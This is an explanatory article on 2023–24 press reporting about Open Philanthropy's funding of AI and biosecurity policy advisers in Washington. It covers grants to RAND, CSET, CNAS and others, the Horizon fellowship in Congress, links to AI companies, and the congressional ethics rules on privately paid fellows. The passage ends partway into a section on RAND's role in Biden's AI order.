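# Press scrutiny of effective-altruist funding for AI biosecurity advisers in Washington

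## Who were the biosecurity advisers, and who paid for their work?

Between October 2023 and March 2024, a few reporters, chiefly Brendan Bordelon of the news outlet Politico, wrote about who funded a group of policy experts in Washington. The experts worked at think tanks, in congressional offices and in federal agencies, and they advised the government on artificial intelligence, biological weapons, or both. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. Critics said the advisers were acting for the movement and that officials mistook them for neutral experts. The advisers and the foundation denied this.

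### Biosecurity and effective altruism

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and preparing for outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Physicians, microbiologists, arms control lawyers and former intelligence officers work in the field. They watch for new outbreaks, plan how to distribute drugs and vaccines, and write safety rules for laboratories.

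The field predates the present interest in AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy considered the leading think tank of its kind in the United States, was founded in 1998. In 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. In a 2015 study, the centre asked experts how likely a bioterrorist attack was, and they disagreed considerably. Open Philanthropy counted both projects among the centre's most valuable work in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), which explains what was then the foundation's largest biosecurity grant. Even before anyone worried about chatbots, officials trying to gauge the threat had to rely on experts who disagreed about it.

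Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and its early recommendations included malaria nets. Adherents commonly rank causes by how much is at stake, how little attention they already get, and whether more effort would help. Some give priority to preventing human extinction, arguing that it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards. By October 2023 the public knew the movement largely through its most famous adherent, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then on trial for fraud over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

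This way of ranking causes favours pandemics and AI for the same reasons. Either could in principle kill on an enormous scale, and in the mid-2010s few philanthropists paid for policy work on them. Open Philanthropy grouped its programmes on both under "global catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk threatens very many lives, while an existential risk threatens humanity's survival. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Critics and defenders of the advisers often had different kinds of risk in mind.

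Much of the work overlapped with ordinary public health. The Hopkins centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks and the rest on general preparedness. Open Philanthropy thought this reasonable because disease surveillance and distributing medicines help against both small and very large outbreaks.

### The claim about AI and biological weapons

AI biorisk is the risk that AI systems help people make or spread dangerous biological agents. A chatbot might guide a malicious amateur through steps that once required a trained virologist, and design software might help a skilled group make a germ more dangerous than those found in nature. The main measure of this risk is uplift, meaning how much better people do at such a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone.

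Few people in a Senate office can test a claim like that, because it requires knowledge from virology laboratories and intelligence files, and nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment. So officials judge the claim partly by who makes it. An AI company that warns about its own products has an obvious interest in the rules that might follow. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, critics saw the proposal as a way to keep competitors out. Campaigners have a cause to promote. A biologist who has spent a career on epidemics, or an analyst who has managed intelligence research, appears to have neither motive.

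In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the research institute RAND and a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified alongside him. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Bordelon. The remark is weak evidence of influence on law, but a senator would probably not say the same about a company's lobbyist.

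In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its case for the 2019 grant that launched CSET, Open Philanthropy put heavy emphasis on the centre's first director, Jason Matheny. Matheny had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The foundation had asked leaders in defence and intelligence about him, and concluded that he was "respected and considered well-informed and credible in the relevant circles". It added that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with the money available, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

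A critic can read that as a plan to install a sympathiser where officials would trust him, but it is also roughly what any donor would look for in the founder of a think tank. The milder reading is favoured by two details: the foundation published its reasoning online, and it listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might prompt premature regulation of AI, which it thought could do harm. A funder trying to buy regulation would be unlikely to worry about that, although by 2023 several of the experts the foundation paid did favour licensing.

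### The foundation and its grants

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Bordelon put his fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023. Tuna is a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the same award often appears in both foundations' records. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

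Bordelon's figures mostly match those records. The most prominent case is RAND, which has advised the US military since the 1940s. Bordelon reported that it received two awards in 2023, $5.5 million in April for research on "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives the same amount and month for the first award. But "potential risks from advanced AI" is the name of the Open Philanthropy programme that made the gift. Matheny, by then RAND's president, was free to spend the money as he chose, and Open Philanthropy wrote that he had put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Bordelon's other description of the gift, as money to research existential AI risk, is therefore too narrow.

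The $10 million figure for biosecurity comes from Bordelon. When asked about the combined sum of more than $15 million, RAND's spokesperson said it had no bearing on RAND's recommendations, and Bordelon reported no dispute over the amount. Open Philanthropy made a third gift, of $10.5 million, in the month the article appeared. According to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided this money among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for the study of China and the research fund. The gift brought the total for 2023 to $26 million, a good part of which was not directly related to AI or biosecurity.

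Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million at its launch and $42 million more in 2021. The first figure matches the grant page. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. The $42 million is the increase that CSET announced, along with total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The foundation's three grants add up to $101.9 million, so the accounts roughly agree on the total but differ on the individual grants. CSET also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, a university technology network and Georgetown for their support, but Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of its budget.

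The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, received much less. Bordelon singled out a 2020 grant for the work of Paul Scharre, a researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI. That grant was $116,744, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. A more important grant to CNAS, for AI governance, came in July 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists it at $4,816,710, and an April 2024 update raised it to $5,149,398, the figure in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

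The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks and pays them. It grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, which set aside $2,869,940 for it in January 2022. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, would not tell Bordelon how much more it had given since. Granted AI, a database compiled from tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, out of about $12 million in total foundation grants to Horizon. If the database is right, Horizon still depended on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its foundation money, though the two were legally separate by then.

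The first fellows give some idea of who the junior advisers were. Of the 15 whom Open Philanthropy described in 2022, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. The biosecurity fellows included a resident physician from Stanford, a lawyer specialising in nuclear and biological arms control, and a former government contractor who had designed programmes to reduce biological and chemical threats. Two of the five went to the Hopkins centre, one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one to the Pentagon's policy office and one to the Department of Health and Human Services. At Hopkins and NTI, Open Philanthropy was paying for the fellows and for much of their hosts' work.

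Bordelon's October article does not mention Hopkins or NTI, although both had more history in biosecurity than the organisations it named. NTI is a nonprofit that works against nuclear and biological dangers. Its grants began with $6 million in 2017, as Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* sets out. The Hopkins centre received a second and larger grant in 2019, which Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* puts at just over $20 million. The main awards to all six organisations up to the end of 2023 were these:

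| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | January 2017 | $16 million over three years | General support, health security, catastrophic pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | September 2019 | $20,192,755 over three years | Biosecurity and catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2023 | $10 million over three years | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
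| NTI | October 2017 | $6 million over three years | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| NTI | 2020 | $8 million over three years | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, particularly for security and AI | Open Philanthropy |
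| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years, as updated in 2024 | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| Horizon (before its launch) | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | First group of fellows, in AI and biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | General support | Granted AI |
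| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund on emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Bordelon |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Open Philanthropy |

These awards total about $208 million, almost half of which went to CSET. About $70 million was specifically for biosecurity, at Hopkins, NTI and RAND. The term "biosecurity adviser" covers people in quite different positions. Hopkins had worked on biosecurity for nearly two decades before its 2017 grant, while CSET would not have existed in the same form without Open Philanthropy. Analysts at CSET and RAND covered biological weapons as one of several subjects.

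The dates also rule out the crudest version of the proxy charge, that Open Philanthropy chose the Hopkins centre in order to be told that AI makes bioweapons easier to build. The foundation's reasons for the 2017 grant were all about pandemics, and no chatbot of that year could have helped anyone make a pathogen.

It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy could steer the centre afterwards. In 2017 the foundation noted that Hopkins ranked catastrophic risks lower than it did, but it was not much troubled because the centre was open to its continuing input on which projects to pursue. It also argued that the grant would make the centre more independent, because Hopkins then relied heavily on government contracts and could speak more candidly without them. But the grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, and the foundation expected the centre's annual budget to reach roughly $8 million,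 so Hopkins would still have a dominant funder, though one that attached few conditions to the money.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The funders also had connections to the companies whose products the advisers discussed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine told Bordelon that the money supported safety work and bought no equity. In 2016 Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's company. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

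The ties to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, were closer. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Moskovitz was one of the investors in its $124 million funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and its director of AI strategy in 2023, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was a former housemate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the family tie when it explained the OpenAI grant, at which time Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei were engaged.

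Luke Muehlhauser's position is the most relevant to the think tanks. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and was one of Anthropic's four directors. He had investigated the first CSET grant and recommended the RAND gifts of April and October 2023. In September 2023 Matheny, who received those gifts for RAND, joined the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

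A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, could distort a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Levine answered that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Both answers address only money. A director also owes loyalty to his company, so by this definition Muehlhauser had a conflict even if it never changed a grant.

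Critics also saw a commercial motive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench them. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies and leave start-ups and independent researchers free. Both could be right at different times, because a rule that applies only to the largest models burdens today's leaders but later hinders any start-up that grows large enough to challenge them.

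The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman wanted licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, which makes personal enrichment an unconvincing motive. His promise does less to address a simpler concern, that people who had worked, lived and invested together tended to see AI the same way, and that Washington was hearing their view from several respected institutions at once.

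### The main articles

Bordelon's first article opened a series, and other newspapers later picked up the subject.

- 13 October 2023, Politico: *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, on Open Philanthropy's grants and the Horizon fellows.
- 3 December 2023, Politico: *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants...*, on congressional fellows whose backers included Google and Microsoft.
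- 16 December 2023, Politico: *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*, on RAND.
- 26 December 2023, Politico: *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, on lawmakers' objections to research money for RAND.
- 30 December 2023, Politico: *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, on the culture clash between the newcomers and the capital.
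- 23 February 2024, Politico: *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, on AI safety groups that had begun to lobby Congress.
- March 2024, New York Post: a tabloid article on the same subject.

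## What did reporters find about fellows paid to work in Congress?

In the first article of the series, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen Horizon fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, just as the Senate was working out how to regulate AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three colleagues for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed licences for companies working on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come to the Senate directly from OpenAI.

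Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both important for AI bills, and for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Bordelon found several of these placements on Horizon's website. Rounds's office did not reply to him, and none of the offices that replied denied having a fellow.

The evidence about what the fellows did in Congress is weaker. Bordelon wrote that they appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. He cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress among the things fellows would do. He also cited photographs showing at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But the web page was a general job description, and aides often sit in on their senators' meetings. The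 article does not identify any bill or clause that a fellow wrote.

### How a fellow got to a Senate office

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, is a political scientist who worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the fellowship to a hiring problem there. CSET kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot wanted somewhere to send the technical people first.

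Open Philanthropy, which Zwetsloot knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to try the idea out. He had no legal entity and had never run a nonprofit, so the foundation housed the project for its first round. He said he ran it independently. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had consulted for Open Philanthropy in that period, and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The two accounts are compatible, though a consultant's client usually has some influence over the result.

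Horizon chooses the fellows. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he looked for humble people with varied perspectives who wanted to work in public service. They also had to be willing to live on a government salary long term, because they were meant to stay.

Fellows then do about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They learn who the main players in Washington are and how to write for policymakers, and they hear from guest speakers who have worked there. The course has probably changed over time. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice for a later group, also lists "AI and biosecurity policy debates" among the topics. If the funder's outlook reached fellows through Horizon at all, it most likely did so during this training, because Horizon sets the curriculum. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not impart policy positions, but Bordelon's article does not describe the sessions,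 so there is little evidence to check his claim against.

Fellows then look for a host, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a procedure for the 2027 group that is consistent with his account. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. The introductions can still affect where fellows apply, because an engineer who knows nobody in Washington will probably start with the offices that Horizon knows.

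Horizon starts paying fellows once they have a match. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year, a health insurance stipend and some money for professional development, while junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, received $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept the pay modest to avoid attracting people who would later refuse a government salary. Placements lasted a year or two, and a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

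Horizon checked in occasionally to offer career support, but Zwetsloot said that the fellow and the host decided what the fellow worked on. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee's spokesperson said that its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff.

The foundation decided whether the programme would exist and how large it could be, Horizon chose the fellows, and the congressional offices decided which fellows to take and what work to give them. A funder could not easily use this arrangement to get a particular clause into a bill. It would work much better for getting more people who take catastrophic risks seriously into government, because the funder would never have to instruct anyone.

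Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turned down money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Under that policy, Horizon could still accept money from a donor with a general view of which problems matter. Horizon had other supporters by then, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and Zwetsloot said that it would need a wide range of them to last.

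### The biosecurity fellow in Senator Young's office

Only one of the congressional placements in Bordelon's article was clearly about biosecurity. Senator Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office "has limited involvement in AI policymaking" and focused more on the senator's role on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body Congress set up to study what biotechnology means for national security.

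The spokesperson's reply answers an article about AI fairly well, but it is less reassuring about biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy also funded heavily. By the spokesperson's own account, a fellow on Horizon's payroll was helping a senator with official work on biotechnology. For anyone worried about the foundation's influence on biosecurity policy, the commission is more relevant than the AI bills.

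But the placement shows only that the fellow had access. Bordelon did not report what the fellow advised, whether the fellow ever raised the risk that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether Young or the commission changed position on anything. A biotechnology commission also works on matters unrelated to engineered pandemics, such as manufacturing and competition with China. The only source is a spokesperson, who had an incentive to play down the fellow's role.

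The article also used its categories loosely. Bordelon counted Young's fellow with the others by describing biosecurity as closely related to AI. The two are sometimes closely related, but one of Horizon's first fellows helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free Covid tests and masks, work that a critic of Open Philanthropy's views on AI would have no reason to object to. Zwetsloot cited it to the Chronicle as a highlight of the first year.

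### The ethics objection

Two people with experience of congressional ethics criticised the arrangement, for different reasons. One was Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. He described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers inserted into Congress and called this a conflict of interest.

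That description is imprecise, because Open Philanthropy has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic but is not an AI company. Levine called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were after money. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals, and that fellows disagreed with one another about existential risk from AI.

Stretton's objection is strongest in the case of Blumenthal's office. The senator wanted AI licences, the head of OpenAI had publicly asked for them, and the fellow had just left OpenAI. A spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and replied that Blumenthal made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that people who have worked at the large AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. That may well have been true of this fellow,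 but neither article establishes whether it was.

Heinrich's spokesperson likewise said that the senator decided his own policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research that includes some AI provisions. By October the committee had hired that fellow full-time. These answers are about who had the final say. A senator does have it, but he chooses among options his staff give him, and few staff members understood AI well enough to suggest others. Zwetsloot did not really disagree. He told Bordelon that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

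David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group using an arm's-length foundation to supply foreign policy experts to Congress. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

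"Covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had a public web page about the fellowship and Horizon published its fellows' names, biographies and placements. Skaggs still had a point about the limits on what an outsider could learn. Levine would not disclose the foundation's later spending on fellows, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. None of the Senate offices said whether the senator knew who was behind Horizon when the fellow arrived.

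### Did Horizon select for belief?

Both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. He found a document that seems to contradict them, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, while it was still setting up the fellowship. In it, the foundation described the programme as open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023 the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

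Read literally, the document and the denial can both be true. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think that most claims about them are wrong, and a programme can consider such people without excluding anyone else. But applicants read such documents for hints about who is wanted. Candidates who thought that talk of extinction was a distraction from biased algorithms would probably have felt less welcome after reading that sentence, and some would not have applied. The document also casts some doubt on Levine's statement that the foundation took no active part in screening, since the foundation was at least maintaining a text about whom the programme wanted.

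Where Horizon advertises could also attract like-minded applicants without anyone asking about their beliefs. An opportunities board run by the effective altruism movement listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks" and also suggested it as a way to build skills and career capital. Readers of that board are disproportionately likely to share the movement's priorities. But Binghamton University, a public university in New York State, advertised the fellowship to its students and graduates, and so did a general job board. These notices date from two or three years after Bordelon's article, so they are better evidence about later groups of fellows than about the one he covered.

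In 2022 the Horizon fellowship openly sought people who shared its funder's concerns, but nobody has shown that it rejected people for disagreeing. Comparing applicants' views with those of the people it accepted would provide much better evidence, but Bordelon's article has no such figures.

### Which rules applied

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, and Lazzaro repeated this. The claim is right about federal agencies but appears to be wrong about Congress.

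The IPA allows temporary assignments to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* lists the bodies that qualify, which include executive agencies, military departments, courts, and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not senators' offices or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office does not much resemble the legislative bodies already listed. The House and Senate also have their own rules for fellows, which would be odd if the IPA already governed them.

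Three sources set out the rules for the different kinds of placement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the IPA in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). The Senate's guidance is in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The version cited here has pay figures for 2025 and may differ in places from the 2023 wording. The House's guidance is in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022).

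| | Federal agency, under the IPA | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may pay | The home organisation; the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it | An outside sponsor, if the programme mainly educates the fellow | An outside sponsor, if the programme mainly educates the fellow and gives special interests no undue advantage |
| Work that is off limits | Matters that affect the financial interests of the fellow or the fellow's employer | Issues related to the funder's interests | Duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly |
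| Disclosure | A public or confidential financial report, for some posts | The supervisor publicly reports the source and amount of pay | The sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing |

The IPA is a well-established route into the agencies, but in the agreements GAO reviewed at four of them, the government usually reimbursed the home organisation for all or most of the person's salary. A typical case was a professor on loan from a university. The law also lets the outside organisation pay the whole cost, so Horizon's donor-funded arrangement could be legal, but it was not typical.

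The IPA rules also require the person to have held a career position with the home organisation for at least 90 days. A university professor easily meets this requirement, but it is less obvious how a fellow would if Horizon had recruited them to work somewhere else. Bordelon did not explain how the fellows at Defense, Homeland Security and State had qualified, or whether they had used the IPA at all. Federal records would not help much, because GAO found that the personnel office's data were too incomplete to show how often the government as a whole used the programme. Each of the four agencies took in fewer than 100 people a year through it between 2016 and 2020.

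Federal conflict-of-interest law covers people on IPA assignments, and all four agencies told GAO that they vetted them as they would permanent staff. But the main prohibition concerns financial interests. It would bar a fellow from taking part in a decision that affected Horizon's finances, but would not apply to a fellow who favoured strict rules on AI because he believed, as Open Philanthropy did, that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

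The Senate's rule is potentially much stricter. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's guidance, a fellow whose pay comes mainly from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to the funder's interests. Stretton told Bordelon that there should be a restriction much like this one, but readers of the article would have taken that for one watchdog's opinion about a gap in the law.

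The guidance leaves open two points that determine whether Horizon's fellows broke the rule. The first is who counts as the funder. Horizon paid the fellows, but Open Philanthropy had funded the first fellows and helped to fund Horizon's launch, with money that came mostly from one married couple. The words "primarily funded" suggest that the committee would consider who funds the sponsor, although a sponsor with several donors could argue that no single donor was responsible.

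It is also unclear what counts as an interest. The Senate rule on legislation quoted in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest* is about financial interests. If the fellowship rule means the same thing, the concern would be Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and it would apply to a fellow working on AI licences. Young's biosecurity fellow would be fairly safe. If an interest includes a cause that the funder wants to promote, a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy could not work on AI or biosecurity, which would defeat the purpose of the programme. That reading would also cause trouble for any scientific society that pays scientists to advise Congress on science. The financial reading therefore seems more likely, but it is only an interpretation. Bordelon did not report any complaint to either chamber's ethics committee, or any ruling by one.

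Both chambers also treat private pay as an exception. The House banned private subsidies for official work in 1977. According to a 1990 letter to members, reprinted in the *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the commission behind the ban said that no private party should pay for the House's business and wanted a "wall" between official and private funds. Privately paid fellowships are allowed because they are supposed to educate the fellow.

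This causes a difficulty for Horizon that Bordelon's article missed. The Senate and the House both require that a fellowship mainly benefit the fellow, but Zwetsloot's usual defence was that Horizon existed to meet the government's need for talent. That is an excellent reason to place fellows in an executive agency, since the IPA is partly meant to fill gaps in skills. In Congress, it comes close to describing what the rules forbid, which is a private donor covering an office's staffing needs. Horizon could reply that its fellows receive training and a start in a new career. Under the Senate's guidance, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational, though a senator who badly needs someone who understands AI is unlikely to judge this strictly.

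The House manual gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that keeps paying one of its scientists while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. By that standard, a Horizon fellow on the same committee seems unproblematic, because Horizon sells nothing that Congress regulates. Elsewhere, the manual also rules out indirect benefits to the sponsor or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated. The House Ethics Committee concedes that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees, so the responsibility falls on the member.

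The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. Rule 41, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, covers anyone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay. Their supervisor must report who is paying them and how much when the work starts, every quarter, and when it ends. The 116th Congress sat in 2019 and 2020, so the requirement predates the Horizon story. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

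These reports are only a partial answer to Skaggs. Supervisors had to report the source of a fellow's pay, which was Horizon, so they could fill in the form correctly without mentioning Open Philanthropy. A member of the public who found the form would learn only the name of a small, little-known nonprofit. Fellows would rarely have had to file their own financial disclosures. The salary threshold was $132,552 in 2021, according to a Senate Ethics Committee guide (2021), and had risen to $150,160 by 2025, well above what Horizon paid most of its fellows. If Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from, the rule about the form would have to change so that supervisors also reported who funds the sponsor.

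### Other privately paid staff

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out to Bordelon that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress. They mentioned TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Capitol Hill since the 1970s. The Commerce Committee's aide also said that the committee had long used fellowship programmes. These precedents make it hard to present Horizon as a loophole discovered by effective altruists. They do not answer the complaint that one donor with firm views on AI had started the programme and was still paying for fellows. Bordelon did not say how the other two groups raised their money.

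Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a closer comparison. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, summarises a Politico investigation by Alex Thompson, which found that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. The organisation had similar arrangements for other staff. Two more officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. At the time, Schmidt was investing in AI companies, including a government defence contractor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was running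 "the same playbook".

The method was similar, but Schmidt's conflict of interest was more ordinary. He stood to make money from the companies he had invested in, whereas Moskovitz had promised to give away any return on his Anthropic shares. According to Winters, lawyers at the White House science office urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt's organisation funded. Bordelon's article describes no similar intervention in Congress, where the senator who wants the help also judges whether the fellowship is proper.

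On 3 December 2023, seven weeks after his Horizon article, Bordelon reported the most direct commercial case, that of congressional fellows working on AI whose backers included Google and Microsoft. The ethics rules fit these fellows much better than they fit Horizon's. The Senate's guidance mentions funding from a single industry, and the House's example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll closely resembles their situation. The objection that people with money at stake should not pay for the staff who write the rules applies more strongly to the technology companies than to Open Philanthropy.

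Critics of Horizon also raised an objection that had little to do with profit. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticised licensing, told Bordelon that effective altruists were unusually organised and "so homogenous in their ideology". Groups with other concerns were trying to catch up. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought these groups were far behind in money and influence. The ethics rules deal with who pays a fellow and who benefits, so they barely address her worry that so many of the people advising Congress already agreed with one another.

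## What did they find about RAND and Biden's order on AI?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Bordelon's October article had been mostly about Congress, which had not passed an AI law, but on 16 December Politico published his article about the order, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*. He reported that staff at RAND, which had received several large gifts from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to write it.

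### The recording and the unnamed researcher

Bordelon had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting at which employees raised concerns about the organisation's work on AI. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about the recording in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter, two days after the article appeared. Some employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy since taking Open Philanthropy's money.

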